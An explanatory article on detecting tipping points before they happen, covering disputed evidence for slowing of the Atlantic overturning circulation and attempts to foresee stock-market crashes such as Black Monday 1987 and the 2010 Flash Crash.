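They also object that the current in the fitted model recovers from a disturbance in about four months, whereas in climate models it varies most strongly over periods of 5 to 100 years. A slow natural swing could therefore easily be mistaken for a trend towards tipping. They also question the assumption that λ changes linearly with time. The warming effect of carbon dioxide has grown roughly linearly since 1850, but it would keep doing so only in an extreme scenario of rapid, fossil-fuelled growth.

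This criticism weakens the predicted date of collapse more than it weakens the evidence for critical slowing down. When Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for the uncertainties in the datasets, the decline in the recovery rate was still significant, although its size varied widely. To predict when a collapse will happen, besides detecting this decline, one must assume that a threshold exists and know how the recovery rate will change as the ocean approaches it.

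Simulations with far cleaner data also show that an approaching tipping point is easier to detect than to date. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, checks whether variance is rising at an accelerating rate, as expected near a bifurcation, or only linearly. In all 100 simulated runs of a system with a fold, the method gave a warning before the fold. Its estimates of the fold's location were only moderately accurate, and those made at the earliest warnings put it much too close.

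### What a real slowdown would mean

Even real slowing need not lead to a tipping point. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, ran a simple model of the salt feedback while increasing the supply of fresh water. The current collapsed abruptly when the feedback was strong but declined smoothly and reversibly when it was weak. Variance, autocorrelation and the recovery rate all gave significant warnings in both cases.

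They propose weighing the explanations with Bayes' rule:

odds of tipping after the signal = odds before × (probability of the signal if tipping is coming / probability if it is not)

In an example from Rietkerk and colleagues, experts consider a smooth decline twice as likely as a tipping point, so the prior odds of tipping are 0.5. The observed trend is about five times as common in simulations without a tipping point as in simulations with one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.191. Multiplying the two lowers the odds to 0.0955, a probability of about 9 per cent. A trend that passes the usual significance test has therefore reduced the probability of tipping from 33 to 9 per cent. These numbers are illustrative and are not an estimate for the real Atlantic.

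Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, questions whether the warning would come in time. The signals depend on conditions changing slowly, but greenhouse gases are changing the climate quickly compared with the deep ocean, which takes centuries or longer to adjust. Lohmann simulated 10,000 copies of a simple system pushed rapidly through a fold. Autocorrelation approached 1 and variance rose sharply only well after the stable state had vanished. By then, holding conditions steady would no longer have saved the system, although reversing them quickly enough might have. The delayed signal was also visible mainly across the 10,000 copies. An observer with a single record has to estimate and remove the trend first, and in the simulations this removed much of the rise.

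The current may also have more than two stable states, which makes a collapse harder to forecast. In one model that Lohmann describes, water can stop sinking on one side of the northern Atlantic and continue on the other. Ice-sheet simulations likewise show states in which only Greenland's northern ice or only its southern ice remains. Slowing could precede either a small reorganisation or a full collapse, and the two can't be distinguished from the statistics alone.

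To find out whether an early-warning signal is really due to critical slowing down, and what will follow, researchers need detailed knowledge of the system's possible states, and for that they need a realistic model. Lohmann calls this a catch-22, because the signals appealed to researchers by seeming to make such a model unnecessary. Small errors also limit prediction. In some climate simulations with nearly identical starting states, the current collapses in one run and survives in another. Any warning signal would look the same in both runs, so it would be a false alarm in the second.

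Lohmann admits that this account is deliberately pessimistic, and accepts early-warning signals as one line of evidence if they fit the physics. Van Westen and colleagues looked for a signal with a physical basis. In their simulation, the fresh water that the current carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary reached a minimum before the collapse. Reconstructions of the present ocean indicate that it is heading the same way. By contrast, the standard statistical signals depended on which part of the simulation the researchers analysed. The physical signal is more clearly connected to the salt feedback, but it comes from one model, and Rietkerk and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet know how often it would appear without a collapse.

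### Twenty-seven models without the signal

If the observed slowing came from ordinary climate variability, it should also appear in climate models. Ben-Yami, Boers and colleagues tested this with 27 models' simulations of 1850 to 2014. They calculated the recovery rate, variance and autocorrelation of the current's strength at two latitudes and of the temperature fingerprint.

The 2024 preprint *No critical slowing down* reported a significant slowing in the recovery rate in 36 of 399 series, where chance alone would produce about 20. The excess came from the current itself and was concentrated in a few models. The temperature fingerprint gave no more signals than chance would. The preprint concluded that the fingerprint did not seem prone to false alarms, but that the simulations could neither confirm nor refute its use for detecting a collapse.

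Boers and colleagues (2026) go further in the version published in *PLOS Climate* in October 2026. They report that no model shows critical slowing down in the temperature fingerprint, in marked disagreement with observations, and that in most models the current is not losing stability. They interpret this to mean that the models contain no process unrelated to the current that could produce such a signal in North Atlantic temperatures. The observed signal therefore probably reflects a change in the current, and could mean that the real current is losing stability.

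This makes ordinary variability, as the models represent it, a less likely explanation. It is weaker evidence against causes that the models leave out or get wrong. Many models simulate a strengthening current for much of the historical period, partly because they seem to overstate the effect of air pollution, whereas the observed fingerprint declined. Model output also has no missing measurements, so the comparison can't rule out that changes in how people measured the sea produced some of the signal. The group's earlier work on dataset uncertainties makes this less likely for the recovery rate than for the variance. Another possible explanation is that the subpolar gyre is approaching its own tipping point while the larger current remains stable.

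A missing warning signal doesn't prove that the simulated current is stable, either. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, show that fluctuations unrelated to the tipping can hide the signal. Suppose the measured temperature has a variance of 11, of which 1 comes from the part of the system that is slowing and 10 from elsewhere. When the slowing part is three-quarters of the way to a fold, its variance has doubled to 2, but the total has risen only to 12. Most records would be too short to show such a change.

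The best test of the fingerprint would be whether it gives a warning in models whose current later collapses because of warming. Very few models show such a collapse, and by 2024 nobody had tested the fingerprint this way. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) found signals in the current itself in one full climate model, up to 250 years before it collapsed from added fresh water. But detecting those signals required about 550 years of monitoring, more than three times the length of the temperature record.

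### Machine-learning detectors

A neural network can learn to use features of a series other than variance and autocorrelation. Thomas Bury and colleagues introduced the best-known detector of this kind in 2021, in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*. They generated many random systems of equations, simulated each as it approached a bifurcation, and trained a network to tell whether a series was heading for a fold, one of two other types of bifurcation, or none. The idea is that very different systems behave alike close to the same type of bifurcation, so a network trained on artificial systems might recognise an approaching bifurcation in a real one. They tested the network on series from ecological and epidemic models, a laboratory experiment with sound and heat, and records of past climate shifts. It was better than variance or autocorrelation at distinguishing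 series that tipped from those that did not.

Later researchers trained similar networks to recognise tipping caused by noise or by fast change. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) review this work in *From trends to optimized forecasts*. The networks can give longer warning than the standard indicators, and on data like their training data they detect more tipping events with fewer false alarms. They remain prone to false alarms on data unlike their training data. A network trained on four categories assigns every series to one of them, even if the system fits none. It may also output a probability of 1 well before any tipping, and it is unclear what this means when future emissions could still change the outcome.

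The Atlantic record has filled gaps, changing instruments and slow natural swings, which clean simulations lack and which could mislead such a network. Training on realistic examples without tipping would help, but someone has to know what those examples should look like. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) reports that machine learning detects tipping successfully in artificial data but that researchers have hardly tried it on real data. The network in the nine-lake comparison did no better than chance.

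In October 2026, Caltech's *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* announced "key steps" towards deep-learning models that can predict irreversible shifts in the climate and other systems. Their predictions would be evidence about the Atlantic only if the models also worked on ocean records with the same gaps and noise as the Atlantic's.

### Forecasts that can be scored

A forecast that the current will tip at some unspecified time can never turn out wrong. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore forecast whether tipping will begin within a fixed period, say 20 or 50 years. They count tipping as having begun when some measure of the system, such as the rate of change of the temperature fingerprint, passes a chosen level.

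The forecast relies on α², the square of the recovery rate, which falls in a straight line towards zero near a fold if conditions change steadily. It extends this line to the end of the forecast window and raises an alarm if the line ends below a threshold κ. For example, the Ditlevsens' fitted line reaches zero in 2057. With κ = 0, a forecast made in 2020 would have given no alarm for the next 20 years and an alarm for the next 50. Anyone could check the 20-year forecast in 2040.

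Raising κ catches more real events but also causes more false alarms. The best threshold depends on the loss from each type of error. Suppose the chance of tipping within the window is 10 per cent and a missed event causes a loss of 100 units.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tipping events caught | 80% | 50% |
| Share of non-events with a false alarm | 20% | 5% |
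| Average cost if a false alarm costs 10 | 3.8 | 5.45 |
| Average cost if a false alarm costs 50 | 11 | 7.25 |

The loose threshold is the better choice if false alarms do little harm; otherwise the strict one is. Du Plessis and colleagues add that if an action can help and has no drawbacks, people should take it without waiting for a warning. If the action has serious drawbacks, the warning must come early enough for people to decide on it and carry it out.

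Their scheme makes forecasts testable, but it doesn't make the extrapolation more reliable. The extrapolated line can bend if emissions fall or if a different part of the ocean becomes the slowest to recover. A small tipping point may also come before the large one. Near some other types of bifurcation, α falls linearly instead of α², so assuming the wrong type gives the wrong date.

No one can yet measure how often such forecasts are right about the real climate, so researchers have to test them on large sets of simulations that include both collapses and survivals. They can then compute a score such as informedness, which is the share of collapses caught minus the share of survivals that set off a false alarm. It is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for guessing. In the table, informedness is 0.6 for the loose threshold and 0.45 for the strict one, so the threshold with the higher score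 does not always have the lower cost. A good score on simulations applies to the Atlantic only to the extent that the simulations resemble it.

### What is agreed at the end of 2026

Climate models agree that the circulation will weaken up to 2100, according to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic*. Models of every level of complexity also show that it can weaken abruptly and irreversibly if enough fresh water enters the ocean. In its most recent full assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found no abrupt collapse this century in any model of the generation used in the 27-model study, but it lowered its confidence in this finding from high to medium. Lohmann notes that in some of today's models the circulation does collapse within the next two centuries as carbon dioxide rises. In the few simulations where warming causes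 a collapse, it happens at between 1.4 and 8 °C of warming.

Researchers still disagree about whether the overturning circulation has already weakened. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (Van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) offers indirect evidence that it has. In the paper's detailed ocean simulation, the Gulf Stream drifted north as the circulation weakened, then jumped 219 km within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites have recorded a northward drift near Cape Hatteras since 1993, but no such jump.

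Researchers do not agree on whether the circulation will collapse, or when. Direct measurements cannot yet settle the simpler question of whether it is declining. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic* cites an estimate that answering this requires 29 to 67 years of data from the instruments installed in 2004, so the answer would come between 2033 and 2071.

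## Black Monday 1987 and the search for crash signals in prices

Researchers who study stock markets can draw on more than a century of daily values for the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies. Its largest one-day percentage fall came on Monday 19 October 1987, when it lost more than a fifth of its value. As Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018) recount in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, the selling began in Hong Kong and spread to Europe, then the United States. By the end of the month most major exchanges had dropped by more than 20 per cent.

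No news that day seemed to justify such a fall. Most of the 50 largest daily price changes in American shares between 1946 and 1987 also came without any especially important news, according to a study cited in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (Brée and Joseph, 2010). Crashes caused by outside news are called exogenous, while those caused by instability that has built up inside the market are called endogenous. The lack of news suggests that Black Monday was mainly endogenous, and the instability behind it might have left traces in earlier prices.

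### Selling because prices have fallen

In 1987 many American pension funds used portfolio insurance, a trading rule meant to keep a fund's value above a chosen floor. Suppose a fund worth 100 million dollars must not fall below 80 million, and its rule is to hold shares worth three times the amount by which its value exceeds that floor. It starts with 60 million in shares and 40 million in safe bonds. If share prices fall by 10 per cent, its shares are worth 54 million and the whole fund 94 million. The rule now allows only 42 million in shares, so the fund must sell 12 million. When many funds follow such rules, their sales lower prices further, which forces them to sell more.

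This positive feedback does not by itself explain the size of the crash, because the insurers' sales that day came to only a fraction of 1 per cent of the market's value. Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland, a co-inventor of portfolio insurance, offered an explanation in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990). In their model, many investors know little about the companies they own and treat the price as information. When the price drops, they can't tell whether the sellers have bad news or are just following a rule, so they hesitate to buy.

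In a simplified example with invented numbers, ordinary investors buy one more unit of shares for each point the price falls below 100. As the price falls from 95 to 85, portfolio insurers sell two units per point.

| Price | Ordinary investors buy | Insurers sell | Other sales the market can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 85 | 15 | 20 | −5 |
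| 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 75 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 70 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Normally the market can absorb more sales at a lower price. Between 95 and 85 it can absorb fewer, because each further drop adds more selling by insurers than buying by others. On a graph, the demand curve bends back on itself. If other investors want to sell 4.9 units, the price can stay at 95.1. If they want to sell 5.1 units, a difference too small for anyone to notice, buyers and sellers no longer match at any price near 95, and the price drops to 74.9.

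The edge at 95 is a fold with hysteresis, so buying back the 0.2 units would barely move the price. The price would jump back up only after other investors switched from selling 5 units to buying more than 5.

The outcome also depends on what investors know. If ordinary investors knew that the insurers' sales did not reflect bad news, they might buy three units for each point the price fell, instead of one. The demand curve would no longer bend back, and sales of 5.1 units would lower the price only to 98.3. Gennotte and Leland concluded that crashes would be less likely if insurers announced their trading plans in advance.

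The model shows how a market can crash without news, but not how much of the 1987 fall came from insurers. Portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice, so it can't easily explain why the selling started in Hong Kong. The model also gives little hope of a warning from prices alone. The danger depends on how much selling such rules will trigger after a fall, and past prices needn't reveal this. (In the Flash Crash of 2010, forced selling took only minutes.)

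### A crash that nobody can time

Economists have a more general objection to crash forecasts. If a reliable method showed that prices would crash tomorrow, everyone who knew would sell today and cause the crash then. Traders who foresaw this would sell even earlier. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect all available information, so only unexpected news can cause a crash.

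Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette (2000), in *Crashes as Critical Points*, accept this reasoning and look for a kind of crash that is compatible with it. In their model, traders know how likely a crash is but not when it will come. The hazard rate h(t) is the probability per unit of time that the crash happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. If a crash would wipe out a fraction κ of the price, shareholders lose κh per unit of time on average. They will hold the shares only if the price rises fast enough to make up for this, so as long as there is no crash

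d(ln p)/dt = κ h(t)

Suppose a crash would cut the price by 20 per cent. If the chance of a crash is 1 per cent a day, the price has to rise by 0.2 per cent a day. If the chance grows to 5 per cent, the price has to rise by 1 per cent a day. The price therefore climbs faster as a crash becomes more likely. Traders who know the chance of a crash can't profit from it, because the extra gain only compensates them for the extra risk.

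The hazard grows because traders imitate one another. Each trader buys or sells based on the opinions of a few contacts and a private random impulse. When imitation is weak, the impulses mostly cancel out. As its strength nears a critical value, larger and larger groups agree, and a small push can make them all sell together. Johansen and colleagues assume that imitation strengthens smoothly, reaching the critical value at time tc, and that the hazard grows in proportion to (tc − t)^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. Brée and Joseph object that Johansen and colleagues don't justify these assumptions.

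The critical time tc is the most probable time for the crash, but the crash may come earlier or not at all. By the equation above, the chance of getting from today's price p to the final price p(tc) without a crash is (p/p(tc))^(1/κ). If a crash would take 25 per cent and the price still has 20 per cent to rise, this chance is 48 per cent. The model can therefore accommodate a forecast that no crash follows, which makes a single forecast almost useless as a test. (How often crashes have actually followed large price rises is a separate question, taken up with the AI stock boom.)

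### The log-periodic formula

Real traders range from individuals to giant pension funds. If imitation spreads through a hierarchy of this kind, the hazard rises in waves. Adding up the hazard over time then gives the log-periodic power law:

ln p(t) = A + B(tc − t)^m + C(tc − t)^m cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Logarithm of the price the bubble would reach at tc |
| B | Size of the overall rise; negative, because the price is below its final level until tc |
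| m | Shape of the rise; between 0 and 1, so growth gets ever faster but the price stays finite |
| C | Size of the waves around the rise |
| ω | How slowly the gaps between waves shrink |
| φ | Position of the waves in time |
| tc | Critical time, when the bubble ends |

The waves are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time left, which is why the formula is called log-periodic. Each gap between peaks is shorter than the one before by a factor of exp(2π/ω). Brée and Joseph give 6.36 as the middle of the range of ω found before past crashes, which makes the factor 2.7. If a wave peaks 270 days before tc, the next three peak about 100, 37 and 14 days before tc.

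To estimate tc, researchers look for the curve with the smallest squared distance from the observed prices. For any trial values of tc, m, ω and φ, the best A, B and C follow from three linear equations, so a computer has to search over only those four. Many combinations can fit almost equally well, so the search starts from many points. Researchers then keep the fits in which m and ω lie within the ranges seen before earlier crashes.

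### Fits made after the crash

The formula fits some past bubbles very well. For 1987, Johansen and colleagues obtained a critical time within a few days of the crash. An extended formula with two more parameters fit prices over almost eight years before the crashes of 1929 and 1987, and gave a critical time within two weeks of each crash.

They also cut off the last part of the data to see how early the method could have worked. For 1987 it gave nothing conclusive until about a year before the crash, and for 1929 until about four months before. Even then, several dates fitted the data, and most were too late. The model predicts that some dates will be late, since a crash can happen before tc, but an investor would not have known which date to believe.

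To check whether the pattern also appears in calm times, Johansen and colleagues fitted it to 50 randomly chosen periods of about eight years. Only six gave a close fit with parameters in the expected range, and each of the six came before the crash of 1929, 1962 or 1987. The 1962 crash is their best evidence because they hadn't known about it, although the fit put it at the start of 1963.

They then fitted 1,000 artificial series from a standard statistical model of share prices that does not include imitation among traders. The parameters fell in the expected range for 66 of them, although most of these showed only one or two waves and only two closely resembled the real bubbles. If one period in twenty led to a crash and the method detected every crash, a false-alarm rate of 6.6% would still make more than half of its alarms false.

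Brée and Joseph tested the formula on the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's main share index, from 1970 to 2008. They counted a crash whenever the index fell by at least 25 per cent within 60 weekdays of its highest point in a year. Of the 11 crashes, seven had a best fit with m and ω in the expected ranges. However, Johansen and Sornette had derived those ranges partly from Hang Seng crashes. Of the three crashes they had not used, in 1981, 2000 and 2007, only the 2007 crash had a best fit within the ranges, and that fit gave the correct day.

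They also found that the curve falls for part of the bubble in 18 of 30 earlier fits. This contradicts the theory, in which the expected price rise equals κh, because a falling curve would mean a negative probability of a crash. Other researchers excluded such curves and tested the method on the Dow from 1912 to 2000. It gave an alarm in only 65 of the 229 periods that were followed by a crash within a year.

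Even if the formula were exactly right, tc would be hard to estimate. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, show that one can change tc considerably, adjust φ to compensate, and get nearly as good a fit. They generated 1,000 series from the formula itself, with realistic noise. The average estimate of tc was correct from about 60 trading days before the crash. But in a single series, which is all a real market provides, the standard error was about half the remaining time. With 60 days left, the 95 per cent range therefore runs from today to 120 days ahead.

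The dispute over the 1987 fit is about the same problem. The economist James Feigenbaum found that the evidence for the waves disappears without the last year of data before the crash. Sornette and Johansen (2001), in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, call it naive to remove the data closest to the critical point, where the signal should be strongest. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a forecaster working a year ahead doesn't have those data. In his reply, *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, Feigenbaum complains that Sornette and Johansen kept details of their method secret, so nobody else could reproduce their results.

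### Forecasts made in advance

On 17 September 1997, a French office that protects inventions registered Johansen and colleagues' prediction of market turmoil at the end of October. In late October the American market had its largest one-day loss since 1987, but it rebounded the next day and reached a new high about a month later. Johansen and colleagues count this as a bubble that ended without a real crash.

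*Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* (Laloux, Potters and colleagues, 1999) disclosed an earlier forecast that had failed. In May 1995, Sornette privately predicted that Japanese government bonds would crash at the end of the month. One of Laloux's co-authors, a fund manager, spent a million dollars on options that would pay off if the bonds fell. The bonds didn't crash, and only careful trading prevented a loss. One success and one failure are far too few to judge a method, but anyone who heard only about the 1997 success would have been misled.

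In 2009, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues at ETH Zurich launched *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, a test designed to prevent such selective reporting. They kept their forecasts secret for about six months and promised to reveal all of them, right or wrong. In the meantime they published only a digital fingerprint of each document, which would no longer match if anyone changed a single character. According to the forecasts, each window in the table has a 60 per cent chance of containing the end of the bubble.

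| Asset | Forecast window | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 Oct to 29 Nov 2009 | Growth stopped; an 11% fall came later, about two weeks after even the 90% window had closed |
| Euro-area company bonds | 27 Oct 2009 to 16 Jan 2010 | Growth had already slowed before the forecast; the largest later fall was 0.7% |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 to 25 Feb 2010 | A 13% fall began within the window |
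| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 to 16 Mar 2010 | A 12% fall began within the window, but the price recovered |

Sornette and colleagues count Brazilian shares and gold as successes and cotton as a partial one. But they had not defined success beforehand, and they accept a mere levelling-off as the end of a bubble. Gold's 90 per cent window was almost eleven months long. The report doesn't give how often similar falls begin in randomly chosen windows of the same length, so readers can't judge whether the forecasts beat chance.

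The third round, in November 2010, was much larger and gave forecast windows for 25 assets. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) gave their top score to at least 15 of them and their lowest to three, on a scale they call somewhat subjective. However, at least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last date in the data. One worldwide fall could therefore account for most of the successes, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single success would.

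The experiment also provides little evidence about crashes like 1987. Sornette and colleagues deliberately looked for moderate bubbles because major crashes occur only once or twice a decade, so a test based on them would take longer than an academic career.

*Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) applies the formula to Tehran's stock market bubbles of 2020 and 2023, and lists the American crash of early 2020 among the formula's past successes. That example is doubtful, because the crash came with the COVID-19 pandemic. Nayar and Islam (2024), in *Endogenous Crashes as Phase Transitions*, treat it as exogenous and therefore without early-warning signals. They also point out that researchers have found log-periodic patterns in random noise.

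*Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025) adds investor sentiment and media attention to the price data. This could help identify bubbles that prices alone don't reveal, but *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that such a model may fit past data too closely and needs transparent validation.

*When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) tests the method on simulated networks instead of markets. The method gave accurate early forecasts when the failure process contained log-periodic waves, but it gave no warning in 12 simulations where collapse emerged without them. A high R² did not make a forecast reliable, since the curve can also closely fit data without such waves. The paper recommends checking that the data contain several distinct waves before trusting a forecast.

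### Critical slowing down in share prices

If a crash is a critical transition, critical slowing down should raise both the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation of prices beforehand. Looking for these signals doesn't require a special price curve. Diks and colleagues tested for them, as did Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*.

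| | Guttal and colleagues | Diks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1929, 1987, 2000, 2008 | 1987, 1997, 2000, 2008 |
| Data before each crash | 1,000 trading days | 200 or 500 trading days |
| Rolling window | 500 days | 100 or 250 days |
| End of data for 1987 | 25 August, the Dow's peak | 13 October |

Both groups subtracted a smooth curve from the prices and measured trends with Kendall's τ. Guttal and colleagues used the Dow for all four crashes. They also checked the later crashes in two other American indices, and those of 2000 and 2008 in German and British shares. They found no consistent rise in autocorrelation before a crash in any of these markets. Variance rose strongly before all four crashes in the Dow, and somewhat less reliably in the other American indices.

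They attribute this combination to stronger shocks, which raise the variance but not the autocorrelation. Shocks that keep growing can push even a market that is far from any fold into a crash. The data can't show whether the shocks come from outside news or from the traders' own behaviour.

To count false alarms, Guttal and colleagues searched 115 years of Dow prices for every period in which the trend in variability exceeded a τ of 0.9. They found 16. Five came before the four major crashes, four came before smaller crises, and seven were not followed by a crisis. Every major crash had an alarm before it, but the researchers allowed long gaps between the two. They counted an alarm in 1926 as a warning of the 1929 crash, and one that began in December 1995 as a warning of the crash in March 2000. Only three of the 16 alarms began within a year of a major crash.

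The alarms lasted about 22 years in total, almost a fifth of the record. Random alarms covering as much time would rarely precede all four crashes, so rising variability seems to carry some information. But the signal would have been hard to use, because an investor who left the market at every alarm would have missed more than four years of the 1990s boom.

Diks and colleagues examined different series for different crises. For 2008 they used two measures of financial stress as well as the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The TED spread is the gap between the interest rates that banks and the US government pay on three-month loans, and the VIX measures how much investors expect share prices to fluctuate. The table shows Kendall's τ and, in brackets, the probability that an equally strong upward trend would occur by chance.

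| Crisis and series | Autocorrelation, 200 days | Standard deviation, 200 days | Autocorrelation, 500 days | Standard deviation, 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987, S&P 500 | 0.78 (0.045) | 0.39 (0.31) | −0.57 (0.84) | 0.10 (0.44) |
| 1997, Hang Seng | −0.29 (0.67) | 0.78 (0.24) | 0.39 (0.25) | 0.46 (0.22) |
| 2000, NASDAQ | −0.67 (0.90) | 0.50 (0.062) | −0.56 (0.83) | −0.36 (0.68) |
| 2008, S&P 500 | −0.64 (0.87) | −0.76 (0.95) | −0.56 (0.83) | 0.76 (0.052) |
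| 2008, TED spread | 0.49 (0.19) | −0.86 (0.97) | −0.38 (0.70) | 0.33 (0.33) |
| 2008, VIX | −0.60 (0.87) | −0.74 (0.97) | −0.51 (0.83) | −0.39 (0.71) |

For the first two indicators, only the rise in autocorrelation before Black Monday passes the 5 per cent test, and Diks and colleagues regard it as evidence of critical slowing down. The rise held for many choices of window and smoothing in the 200-day data, but with 500 days of data autocorrelation falls instead. Including a third indicator, they ran 36 tests. Chance alone would produce about two results below 5 per cent in that many tests, and they found two, so the 1987 result could easily be luck. They showed that the other result, for the third indicator and the TED spread, was an artefact of their calculation.

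The two groups' results for 1987 don't directly contradict each other, because Guttal and colleagues ended their analysis at the August peak, seven weeks earlier. If prices did slow down, they may have done so only in those last weeks. Nayar and Islam also found no sign of slowing before falls of 20 per cent in individual S&P 500 shares between 2019 and 2024. Autocorrelation showed no trend before the falls, and volatility rose only weakly.

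### Why autocorrelation works badly in markets

Algae in a lake can take weeks to recover from a disturbance, but in a market, traders can profit from a slow and predictable recovery. If a share's returns, its daily percentage changes in price, had a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.3, traders could expect a rise of 1 per cent to be followed by a further 0.3 per cent the next day. They would buy at once, and the price would make most of that further move the same day. Their trading removes the autocorrelation that the warning method is supposed to measure. Diks and colleagues note that the autocorrelation of returns is typically close to zero and never close to one.

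Diks and colleagues therefore used the logarithm of the price, but this creates the opposite problem. If returns are unpredictable, today's price is yesterday's price plus a random change, so the autocorrelation of prices is close to 1 whether or not a crash is near. Subtracting a smooth curve lowers the autocorrelation to a level that depends mainly on the smoothing. A purely random price series treated in the same way has a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.8. They measured values of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 before Black Monday, so these values alone are not evidence that the market was close to a fold.

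Traders can't remove changes in variance so easily, because they can expect a large price change tomorrow without knowing whether to buy or sell. This may be why variability has been a better warning than autocorrelation, and also why it can't distinguish a coming crash from a turbulent market that keeps rising.

Diks and colleagues add that investors may react to the warning itself. If they trusted a signal and sold when it appeared, they could set off the crash early.

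## The Flash Crash of 2010 and the crypto liquidations of October 2025

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. As on Black Monday, no news explained the fall. By then computers did much of the trading, and their records let researchers reconstruct the event almost order by order. But researchers still disagree about how much each participant contributed.

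The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall without selling their shares. One contract was then worth about $55,000.

### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash that autumn. According to MarketWatch's summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), bad news about European government debt had already unsettled the market, and many buyers had withdrawn. At 2:32 pm in New York, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 contracts to hedge the shares it held. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute,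 whatever the price. The company sold the contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas in an earlier large sale it had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000.

| New York time | Events in the E-mini market | Value of waiting buy orders |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Unsettled trading | Nearly $6 billion |
| 2:30 | Prices already well down on the day | $2.65 billion |
| 2:32 | The program starts selling | |
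| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3% | |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The price falls a further 1.7% | $58 million |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts trading for five seconds | |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to recover | |
| 2:51 | The program finishes | |

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They don't like to hold much for long, so at 2:41 they began selling what they had bought. With few other buyers around, they increasingly sold to one another. In the last 14 seconds before the halt they traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Because the program counted all this trading as volume, it sold faster.

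A simplified calculation shows how strong this positive feedback could be. Suppose fast firms resell each contract h times before a long-term investor buys it. Each contract the program sells then adds 1 + h to the volume, so

extra sales in the next minute = 0.09 × (1 + h) × sales in this minute

If h is zero, selling 100 contracts leads to 9 extra sales a minute later, and the effect soon dies out. If h is 4, the same sale leads to 45. Once h exceeds about 10, sales grow every minute until the order runs out or something stops the trading.

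The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets. They bought the cheaper futures and sold funds that follow the same index, or the shares in it. As share prices dropped, many firms' trading systems paused automatically so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Each firm had good reason to pause, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers for some shares. Orders to sell at any price then met "stub quotes", offers far from the market price that dealers post only because they must always quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about 40 dollars to one cent and recovered within minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2:40.

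### Whether the sale caused the crash

The exchange that runs the E-mini market objected to the emphasis on one order. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, and that the company sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, it accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales. (A program that follows the previous minute's volume would fall behind its 9 per cent target in this way when volume surges.)

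But a share of total volume is a poor measure of pressure on the price, because much of the volume came from intermediaries passing contracts back and forth. The regulators also counted net sales by long-term investors. Between 2:32 and 2:45, sellers in this group sold more than 80,000 contracts and buyers bought about 50,000, a gap of 30,000. The program had sold about 35,000 by then. Without it, the two sides would have been roughly in balance, though some buyers might have bought less if the price had not fallen.

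Intermediaries could not fill such a gap. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade on that day and the previous three. They identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day, never held more than 1,500.

They then tested whether the fast traders had behaved unusually by comparing changes in their holdings with changes in price, second by second. The relationship was essentially the same during the fall as on the previous three days. But the fast traders' usual behaviour could still do harm. On those earlier days, they initiated about 34 per cent of all sales to waiting buyers, but 55 per cent of the last 100 contracts sold before the price dropped a step. They sold to the last buyers at the higher price and left slower traders with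 worse offers. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

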